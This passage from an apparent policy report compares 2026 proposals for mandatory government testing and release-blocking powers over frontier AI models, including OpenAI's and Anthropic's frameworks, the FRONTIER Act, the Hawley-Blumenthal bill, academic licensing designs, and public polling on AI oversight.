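Khan objects that the rule would be weakest when CAISI was busiest, because a model would be released automatically if the testers ran out of time, whereas safety systems usually err towards caution. Khan suggests funding CAISI to match the number of evaluations, or replacing the automatic release with a time-limited extension.

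For example, suppose CAISI can fully test two models a month and five arrive at once. With a 30-day limit, three would launch without a full test. One 30-day extension would let CAISI test two of those three, but it would delay all three launches by a month. If five new models arrived every month, the extension would only postpone the backlog, and CAISI could not keep up without more testers.

There is a good case for OpenAI's default too. An agency that could delay a launch by not finishing its work could block it without giving a reason, and the company would find the delay harder to challenge in court than a written ban. Officials could deliberately delay reviews for a company they disliked, and the Trump administration's dispute with Anthropic shows why developers might fear this. CAISI's small budget and rapid turnover of directors also make ordinary delays likely. Khan accepts that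 preventing a single government censor from controlling a company's releases is a legitimate aim.

The FDA's 30-day rule for drug trials has a similar default, but the FDA can stop a trial. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI could not stop a launch, even if it finished on time and found a serious danger. If CAISI missed the deadline, the public would therefore lose only a published warning.

The default would matter far more in a law that let officials block releases. It could still be reasonable if the review period began only once the developer had handed over everything the testers needed. The agency could run quick automated tests on every model, as in AISI's tiered plan, and get an extension only after a worrying result. Even an overloaded agency would then delay only a few models with worrying results and let the rest launch on time.

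### Anthropic's framework

Anthropic's compute threshold is the same as the EU's and a tenth of the one in the American state laws, but its revenue and research spending tests exclude small companies. A developer that has not yet sold much would still be covered if it spent enough on research.

Developers would test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish the test results when they release a significantly more capable model, and a broader risk report at least every six months. Within six months of the law passing, each developer would also have to start regularly bringing in an independent evaluator with no financial interest in the company.

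The evaluator would have access to the unredacted reports and the developer's most capable models, and could question the company. It would then state in a published review whether it agreed with the company's view of the risks. The developer could protect trade secrets but generally could not stop the evaluator from publishing criticism. To keep companies from choosing a lenient evaluator, the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. A shared industry fund could pay them, and a government agency might eventually take over the work.

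Anthropic presents the blocking power as a set of options and suggests that a government could start with something lighter. An agency could act if:

- the developer had not completed or published a required report or evaluation;
- the evaluator was not independent or qualified enough;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the developer's own assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place.

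The agency could seek fines or bar the developer from releasing more covered models until the developer fixed the problem. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict a model already in use.

The ground about time and access would address a problem in Anthropic's own record. AISI complained of a "compressed testing window" for Fable 5, which Anthropic launched the day before it published the framework. If such a law had made AISI the required evaluator, the complaint might have justified action against Anthropic.

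The framework also offers several protections against misuse of the power. The agency might have to sue before imposing anything, except for temporary emergency orders, which would lapse unless a court upheld them. It would have to treat models of equal ability alike, and developers could get fast court review. Two days after Anthropic published these ideas, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's two newest models under a law with almost none of those protections.

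One protection Anthropic suggests could make the power hard to use. The agency might be allowed to act only on the four grounds, not on its own assessment of a model's risk. If CAISI found a biological danger but the developer and its evaluator disagreed, officials might be unable to act. The restriction would prevent a politically motivated ban, but it would also let a private evaluator's mistake block action on a correct government finding. A better rule would let the agency rely on its own tests if it published the method and a court could examine the result.

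Another weakness is that a developer could release a new model before anyone independent had assessed it. The evaluator reviews the developer's latest risk report, which could be almost six months old, and does not have to finish a review before each launch.

### What the companies stand to gain

OpenAI would gain a single national rule, a limit on how long testing could delay a launch, and the final decision on releases. It also asks for "legal certainty" so that developers can cooperate on safety. Khan reads this as a request for protection from antitrust law and warns that competitors could use that protection to coordinate their releases. The ban on government use of untested systems might also favour big companies that get through testing first.

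Anthropic markets itself as a careful developer and already publishes risk reports, so complying with the rules it proposes would cost it less than it would cost a rival that doesn't publish them. A company with billions in revenue can also afford outside evaluators more easily than one just above the threshold. But the blocking power would apply to Anthropic's own models, and the company opposes overriding state laws unless the federal law is at least as strong as Anthropic's framework.

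Given these interests, the details each company left open deserve close attention. OpenAI did not specify penalties or when compulsory testing would start, and Anthropic did not choose between its enforcement options. These details would largely determine how much the law constrained the companies.

In July, OpenAI's Lehane (2026) repeated in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that federal experts should lead the testing, and argued that neither an undefined federal process nor a patchwork of state laws would work. After the Fable 5 shutdown and the restricted GPT-5.6 launch, a predictable test with a deadline would have appealed to any developer, whatever its view of regulation.

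Critics from different sides do not want the companies to draft the rules. Hawley responded "no, no, no" to that idea, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. A letter to the Senate, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and signed by groups including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, asked Congress to let the government set binding safety standards. The groups also wanted compulsory independent evaluations both before companies use models internally and before they release them, with states free to go further.

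### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan published on 4 June. The draft would have given CAISI a permanent legal basis and $100 million a year, ten times its current budget, to evaluate models and write voluntary standards, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have needed an outside audit twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In July the sponsors put the rules for frontier models into a separate bill.

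That bill raised the threshold for the strictest checks. They now apply only to developers that, over the previous three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The revenue figure averages about $1.7 billion a year, more than three times the amount in the June draft.

Each of these companies would have to hire a verifier licensed by a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. At least every six months, the verifier would judge whether the company was controlling its models' risks well enough that the benefits outweighed them. This would include the company's internal use of its models. The verifier would send its report to the company and the under secretary at the same time, so the company could not soften it first. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary.

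The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. An order could cover only certain users or purposes, or apply only while a particular safeguard was missing. The secretary would have to describe the danger and the conditions for lifting the order, and a final order would also need written findings of fact. Anthropic got much less information than this in June. A company that defied an order could face civil or criminal penalties, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

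The bill's trigger is broader than the word "imminent" suggests, because it defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending." It defines catastrophic risk much as the state laws do, and such a risk can be present long before anyone is likely to die. The secretary could therefore act early, which is useful for a biological danger, but an official who wanted to punish a company would also have wide discretion.

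The bill partly solves the rising-baseline problem of marginal-risk triggers. It excludes information that people can get in a similar form from a source "other than a foundation model", so a developer could not excuse its model by pointing to a rival's chatbot. But the bill's definition of weapons help covers only assistance that is "not publicly available", and a developer might argue that a rival's public model makes that assistance publicly available. Congress could remove the ambiguity by using the same exception in both places.

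The bill does not require a verifier to test a new model before launch. The developer has to publish its own risk results by launch day, so the secretary might first read about a danger when the model is already out. Verifiers' first reports would also come late, because existing companies would have a year to hire a verifier after the government had licensed one with room for new clients.

The under secretary could raise the bill's compute and revenue thresholds but not lower them. If more efficient training produced a dangerous model below the compute threshold, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

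### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill and the Senate talks

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would give the government the deepest access. Developers would have to hand over a model's code, training data and weights to the Department of Energy on request. The department would have people as skilled as real attackers test the model, then send the developer a formal report. A company that did not take part could not release its model, including as open weights, and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, or about $55 million a day, the minimum fine would be less than 2% of sales.

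The bill does not set a standard that models have to meet, so a developer that cooperated fully could still release a model that the department considered dangerous. The bill also doesn't say whether a developer has to wait for the report before releasing a model. If developers have to wait, a slow test could delay a release indefinitely, but if they don't, the model might be released before the test can protect anyone. A clause with a deadline and a rule for missing it would fix this, but Congress would have to decide whether a developer could release a model when the test is late.

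Hawley and Blumenthal designed the programme as a first stage. The department would have to recommend permanent rules, which could include licensing, within 360 days of the law passing. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Because testing is a young science, it is sensible to learn how to do it before creating a power to ban, but the government would lack that power while models improved quickly.

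A third plan might combine the two halves. In September Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were discussing a bill that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable care, and send government auditors to test its products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). They were also considering a role for federal courts when the government wanted to block a release. The plan would override some state laws, but the senators had not settled how much power the federal government would have. In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released her own principles, which include a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

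### Prospects in Congress

None of these plans had become law by early December 2026. In July, the House Science Committee approved eleven bills containing most of the Great American AI Act apart from the FRONTIER Act, which went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped in September for a hearing in November and perhaps a floor vote on a combined bill in December. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own bill.

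Bills that have not passed expire when this Congress ends in early January. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them in a House controlled by Democrats. Frank Pallone is in line to chair the committee that has the FRONTIER Act, according to *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* (Keith, 2026). House Democrats are also considering a select committee on AI, according to *Rep. Barragán Wants the EPA to Publish Annual Data* (Saxena, 2026).

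The president may be a bigger obstacle. In September Trump said existing powers were adequate, which Reuters took as a sign that he wouldn't sign new AI rules. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. An earlier bill, from December 2024, proposed a stronger system that would have created an AI Safety Review Office and banned the release of risky models. It is now defunct, according to AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024).

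### A regulator for Britain

In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British body that studies AI and society, proposed a UK regulator that could compel access to models, set conditions for their release and intervene against dangerous ones. The proposal goes much further than OpenAI's plan for CAISI, because British officials could act on what they found. It also goes further than Lord Tarassenko's bill, which included no power to demand models.

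When AISI found flaws in Fable 5's safeguards, nobody in Britain could make Anthropic delay the release. Under the proposal, a British regulator could have required a longer test or stronger filters before the model went on sale there. Like any British body, it could not have obtained Mythos 5.1.

A new regulator would also have to compete with AISI for the few people who know how to test frontier models. Britain could avoid this by adopting the split the Commons business committee favours, in which AISI does the testing and the regulator acts on the results.

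### Academic designs for licensing and approval

Scholars have mostly argued over whether government officials should inspect models themselves, and whether they should license models or companies.

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments set the safety outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Developers would have to buy the services of one of these regulators. Private firms can hire experts and update their methods faster than an agency, which is the design's main attraction. The main danger is that they compete for the developers' business, so the government has to watch them closely enough to catch any that are lenient. The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers resemble this design.

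Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would make this kind of oversight optional. Developers that chose to be certified by an authorised private body would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model, which would give them a reason to join without a government order. But the most reckless developers might stay out, and people harmed by a certified model could lose the right to sue its developer. OpenAI's blueprint rejects such blanket protection.

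Khan doubts that the United States needs a new private inspection industry, since it has only around five leading developers. Government testers could be quicker to set up and more independent than private ones, and they would have easier access to the classified information that some tests need. The argument is strong while there are so few companies to inspect, but it gets weaker if each company releases many models a year. Even then, the government could test the riskiest models itself and leave the others to private firms.

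A full approval system would go further and ban every release until officials approved it. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell gave several reasons why this would fit frontier models badly. A drug is a fixed substance, but a developer can keep changing a model after approval, and other companies build it into their own products. Regulators also know much less about what could go wrong with a model than about the side effects of a new drug. Carpenter and Ezell thought that better tests and experience with lighter rules could make approval more workable over time.

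Governments could avoid the problem of a changing product by regulating the company. Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), proposing rules for developers that spend heavily on AI research. Anthropic's framework and the FRONTIER Act also use research or development spending in their thresholds. Under the paper's proposal, officials would examine how a developer manages risk across all its work, including models it has not released. Such checks could have revealed the weak monitoring behind OpenAI's July incident before any product was ready for approval. But a well-run company can still produce a dangerous model, so officials would also need a way to test the model and stop its release.

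## Arguments for and against mandatory powers

Even the leading developers now accept some compulsion. OpenAI opened its June blueprint by saying that the world needs "more than voluntary commitments", and Anthropic set out ways for officials to block a model. The main dispute is over whether officials should be able to stop a release. People who think so usually reason like this:

1. Developers gain by releasing models early.
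2. They can drop a promise when keeping it becomes costly.
3. No payment afterwards can make up for some of the harm a model could do.
4. Only a government can bind every competitor.
5. Therefore, a government should be able to test a dangerous model and stop its release.

The conclusion does not quite follow from the four stated premises, because it also requires officials to use the power well enough to do more good than harm. Many opponents object mainly to this unstated premise, though the stated premises can be challenged too.

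### Whether promises are enough

A developer's self-interest may not be enough protection against a disaster, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Early release brings in customers and investors. A disaster would drive them away, and developers do sometimes hold back, as Anthropic did with Mythos in April. Insurance Journal put Anthropic's value at more than $900 billion in June. Suppose a company worth $900 billion could earn an extra $500 million by skipping a month of tests, at a 1 in 10,000 risk of causing a pandemic that costs $10 trillion. The expected cost to the world is $1 billion, twice what the company gains, but the company's own expected loss is at most $90 million, so it would profit from skipping the tests. The figures in this example are invented, and directors may care about more than money, but a company would still bear a smaller share of the harm from a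 worse disaster.

Private contracts could make promises harder to drop. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes a contract under which developers accept outside supervision, and investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers make that supervision a condition of doing business. This would be stronger than a pledge, since losing insurance or computing power would hurt a developer immediately. But the paper concedes that such a contract is weakest when it matters most, because a developer told to stop years of work could withdraw, restructure, or move the work somewhere the contract doesn't reach. The paper concludes that lasting oversight of the most powerful systems will need a statute.

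Governments drop rules too. New York's legislature removed its ban on unsafe releases before the ban took effect, and Trump revoked Biden's reporting order with a signature. A statute is harder to undo than an executive order or a company policy, because legislators must vote in public to change it.

The point about irreparable harm is strongest for a pandemic, since damages can't bring back the dead and a bankrupt developer couldn't pay them anyway. Opponents reply that delay can also lead to deaths. Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty*, a newsletter article against an international slowdown, asks whether anyone would tell a man with advanced cancer that a committee had banned his treatment. This is a serious objection to a slowdown lasting years. A 30-day standstill on one model would harm patients much less, because they could keep using the previous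 model. Courts can compensate people for most harm from AI, so the argument from irreparable harm supports a power over catastrophic dangers but not a rule that officials must approve every chatbot.

Developers could also try to bind one another. Ramos reports in *What Amodei's call for an AI pause gets wrong* that Demis Hassabis, who recently stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind, has been working on a public-private partnership to set AI safety standards. Such a body might write better technical standards than a legislature could. Ramos objects that it would give companies too much influence over their own oversight, and points out that the race continued after hundreds of people called for a pause in 2023. A reckless developer could also refuse to join, and members that agreed to delay their releases could face antitrust claims that a legal duty to wait would largely avoid.

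### The case for keeping testing voluntary

Legislation is slow, and a test can become too easy within months. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) favours the September accord partly because it is flexible and avoids licensing. Londoño adds that the Federal Trade Commission could punish a company that broke its public promises.

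A statute can, however, set out who may demand a model, what evidence justifies an order and how a developer can appeal, while leaving the agency to choose and update the tests. But officials could then choose a test that a company they dislike is likely to fail.

Governments also lack testers. A national security professional quoted in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) said policymakers had "no independent capacity for evaluation". CAISI could not thoroughly review every release on its current budget. But voluntary testing needs testers too, and a law could limit reviews to the few most capable models. The shortage is a better argument against giving officials the power to block models before hiring anyone to test them. Without testers, officials would depend on what companies told them about each other, as they did at first in June.

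Delay could also help rivals abroad. Stefanie Kam, a security scholar at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, told Insurance Journal that American companies could adapt to a narrow export order but that a sweeping one "risks pushing innovation offshore while China advances". The risk depends on how long the delay lasts. If closed models lead open-weight ones by four to seven months, as AISI found on cyber tasks, a 30-day standstill would use up at most a quarter of that lead, while a six-month ban could use up nearly all of it. The developer could keep working on its next model during the delay, so its sales would suffer more than its technical lead.

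Other countries could reduce this disadvantage by requiring the same tests. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr that countries such as India, Japan and Brazil, together with EU members, require testing before release as a condition of access to their combined markets. A Chinese company that wanted to sell there would have to comply, but one that gave its model away might not care about losing access.

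### Candour and confidential reporting

Opponents of compulsion also argue that developers tell testers more when nobody can use the answers against them. For comparison, NASA has collected confidential reports of aviation mistakes and near misses since 1976 from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others, and it removes their names before sharing the findings. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can't use a report to punish the person who filed it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of an unintentional violation some other way, the person can usually avoid a penalty if they reported it to NASA within ten days. NASA collects the reports because it has no power over anyone's licence, so people have less reason to fear it.

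People have filed well over a million reports. This suggests that they trust the system, although nobody can know how many they would have filed without the protection.

Supporters of mandatory powers can use the same example, because confidential reporting in aviation works alongside some of the strongest powers any safety regulator has. The FAA protects people who report a problem, but it can still ground an unsafe aircraft.

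The comparison is weaker for AI in other ways. A pilot who reports to NASA is one of hundreds of thousands, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, so a detailed report would often identify the company. Pilots also usually report something that has already happened, while a developer would be reporting a danger in a product it is about to sell. A promise never to act on that information would defeat the purpose of the test.

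Little direct evidence exists on AI developers' candour. As HSF Kramer notes, Anthropic gave the government a preview of its model and worked with officials to reduce the risks, but still received the June order. Another developer might conclude that cooperation offers no protection. But the finding behind the order came from Amazon, not from anything Anthropic had admitted, and Anthropic responded to the order by promising testers more access. Anthropic was trying to get its models back at the time, so the promise is weak evidence of what a company would share freely.

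A law could copy part of the aviation system by waiving fines for dangers that a developer reports promptly and punishing concealment. The waiver would remove one reason to hide a bad result. But the regulator could still halt the model, and a company might fear a delayed launch more than a fine.

### Political abuse and capture

A government that can block models could use that power to punish companies that displease it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute condemned the June order even though both are critical of Anthropic's approach to regulation. They argued that "arbitrary, unexplained" use of export controls would make companies slow down new models, and that the government should not "hang a Sword of Damocles over every lab's head", according to the R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation*.

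A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export*, raises a different worry. Its author had hoped developers would keep enough bargaining power to refuse government uses such as domestic surveillance, but thought the treatment of Anthropic made this less likely. If officials can stop a company's products at will, the company will find it harder to refuse their other requests.

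One reply is that officials issued the June order without any AI statute, so leaving Congress out did not prevent the abuse that critics fear. De Mooy accepts that security reviews before release are reasonable in principle, but objects to a discretionary review, which depends on relationships and often on politics, in place of one with published thresholds, time limits, clear outcomes and accountability. *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that Trump's June executive order does not say who may order a company to halt a deployment. It also quotes Anthropic's position that a blocking power should be part of a "transparent, fair, clear" statutory process.

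A written procedure is better than an improvised one only if officials have to use it. If Congress created a careful new power and left the old ones alone, an official who found the new procedure inconvenient could go back to export controls. Congress would therefore need to make officials use the new law whenever they restrict a model because of what it can do, and limit export controls to real exports. Even then, an order as unfair as the June one might be harder for a company to overturn if Congress had plainly authorised it. The June order was vulnerable in court because its legal basis was doubtful. With a clear statute, an appeal on the facts would matter more than it does now.

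Critics who think the June order was badly made disagree on what should replace it. Publishing the rules would largely satisfy De Mooy, but it would not answer an objection to licensing itself. Londoño supports the voluntary accord but thinks it leaves unclear when the government may intervene. That is a problem for a voluntary system because a company can't know whether keeping its promises will protect it from an order.

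Capture is the opposite danger, in which large companies control the regulator or write rules that keep competitors out. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the American think tank CSIS, compared state AI bills up to June 2026 and found that the strictest had failed, while modest ones resembling industry practice had become law. Legislators may have sensibly copied methods that already worked, but companies may also have accepted only the rules they were already following.

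But voluntary systems are at least as easy to capture, since the companies write the standards themselves. Some of the national security professionals also warned that officials without technical knowledge rely too much on industry's claims, and that companies could exploit this reliance to put profit ahead of the public interest. Hiring government testers who can check those claims would help under either a mandatory or a voluntary system.

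Remedies for political abuse can conflict with remedies for industry capture. An agency that ministers can't overrule is safer from political favouritism, but it may grow closer to the companies it deals with every day. Giving ministers more control could weaken those ties, but it could also make it easier for them to punish a company over a grudge. Publishing the agency's decisions and its contacts with companies would help with both problems.

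### A legal power in reserve

Some people would keep testing cooperative in ordinary cases and use legal powers only when cooperation fails. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes one way to reach that arrangement. A developer promises to have specific safeguards in place if a model gains a specific dangerous ability, and to delay the model if necessary. Companies can try such commitments voluntarily, and regulators could later enforce the ones that work. The EU already prefers informal dialogue, with formal powers in reserve.

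A reserve power encourages cooperation only if companies that cooperate are less likely to face an order. Suppose an order would cost a developer $1 billion and cooperating with the testers would cost it $50 million. If the chance of an order is 40% for a company that refuses and 10% for one that cooperates, cooperating saves an expected $300 million and is clearly worthwhile. If the chance is 40% for refusing and 38% for cooperating, it saves only $20 million, and the company does better to refuse. In symbols, cooperation pays when

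*c* < (*p* − *q*) × *L*

where *c* is the cost of cooperating, *L* is the loss from an order, and *p* and *q* are the chances of an order after refusing and after cooperating. A bigger penalty does little if officials seem to issue orders at random, because *p* and *q* are then almost equal. This is the practical cost of restricting a company that has cooperated.

The formula also shows a problem with voluntary access. If a developer suspects its model is dangerous, testing might prove it. If testing raised the chance of an order to 60%, while refusing left it at 40%, cooperating would cost the company an expected $200 million on top of the $50 million. The developers whose models most need testing would therefore have the most reason to refuse. Officials could change this by making refusal a ground for an order, but testing would then be compulsory in effect.

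Something close to that happened with GPT-5.6, which OpenAI held back at the government's request. *The Law of Stop* describes the company as complying "under protest". Axios' *AI+ Government* observed that after Fable, AI companies needed to keep the government happy. Yet the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision to release a model, which left the company with no formal decision to challenge. HSF Kramer advised businesses facing similar action to consider negotiating, which might bring faster and better results than a lawsuit. The advice is sensible for one company, but if every company follows it, no court will rule on what officials may do.

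A more honest arrangement would make access compulsory for the most capable models and hold only the power to stop them in reserve. Officials need to see a model before they can sensibly decide whether to use that power. Testers and developers could still settle most problems by discussion, as AISI and OpenAI did in 2025, and draw on the developer's knowledge where it is most useful, in choosing remedies. A company that fixed a flaw could reasonably expect not to receive an order.

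### What polls and expert surveys show

Americans mostly favour compulsion when pollsters offer it as a choice. Two of the surveys come from organisations active in the debate. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, commissioned the *National Tracking Poll* (2026), and *AI Toplines* (2026) comes from the AI Policy Institute, which studies AI's risks. The *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) is from Verasight, a polling company. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports a Quinnipiac University poll, and El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* gives some further figures from it. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll.

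| Poll | Sample in 2026 | What the pollsters asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARI | 750 Republican voters, 8–10 May | Should the law require independent security testing, should companies test voluntarily, or neither? | Required 71%, voluntary 17%, neither 12% |
| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters, 10–11 June | Should government safety review before release be required or voluntary? | Required 65%, voluntary 22%, not sure 14% |
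| Verasight | 1,690 adults, 18–19 June | Should the federal government have authority to block a system "found to pose a risk"? | Support 81%, oppose 19% |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 1,277 adults, four days to 20 September | Is it more important to develop AI safely or for the US to stay ahead? | Safely 73%, ahead 23% |
| Quinnipiac | 1,202 adults, 24–27 September | Should companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development? | Yes 86% |

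The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports majority support for oversight in all eight versions of its question, ranging from 59% to 78% depending on the wording. The lowest figure came from a question about government testing that mentioned critics' fears that it would give the government too much influence over private companies and slow American development. In another version, 65% supported a formal review after reading critics' warning that officials could gain too much control over which products reach the public. Respondents came from opt-in online panels, so the true error could be larger than the stated margin of 4.2 points.

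Some questions also left out reasonable answers or relevant details. ARI asked how the government should approach risky AI systems and offered a review like the FDA's, compulsory government approval, or "neither". Voluntary testing was not an option, so the 91% who chose one of the first two may not all support banning unapproved models. Verasight asked about a case where somebody had already found a risk, but didn't specify how serious it was or who had found it.

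People support mandatory powers more than they trust the government to use them. When Verasight asked who should generally have the final say in safety disputes, 49% chose the government, 15% chose AI companies and 35% were unsure. When asked whom they trusted more to judge the safety of Anthropic's model, 30% chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic and 56% didn't know enough to say. In a Gallup survey, 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, while 48% wanted the government to test them and 37% wanted the companies to do so. In an AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

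Many people are wary of the companies' own proposals too. In Verasight's survey, 43% thought the proposals were mainly meant to benefit the companies by favouring established players, while 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public.

Experts are more divided about what form regulation should take. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security professionals. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, funded the survey. Of the 42 respondents who answered the cybersecurity section, 93% wanted some regulatory standard. The institute's press release called this support for "mandatory regulations", but only 26% chose mandatory federal requirements across all sectors. Another 36% preferred a mixture of federal and sector rules, and 31% preferred standards for each sector. Asked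 to weigh speed against safety, 38% of all respondents chose "balanced", 32% leaned towards safety and 29% towards speed. They answered before the summer's incidents, which the lead author expected would have influenced the results.

In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal asked foreign policy experts what they expected by 2035. Only 5% thought that domestic institutions such as regulators and courts would keep up with AI, and regulatory capture was among the experts' main concerns. More than 70% said that a serious AI accident was the most likely trigger for change.
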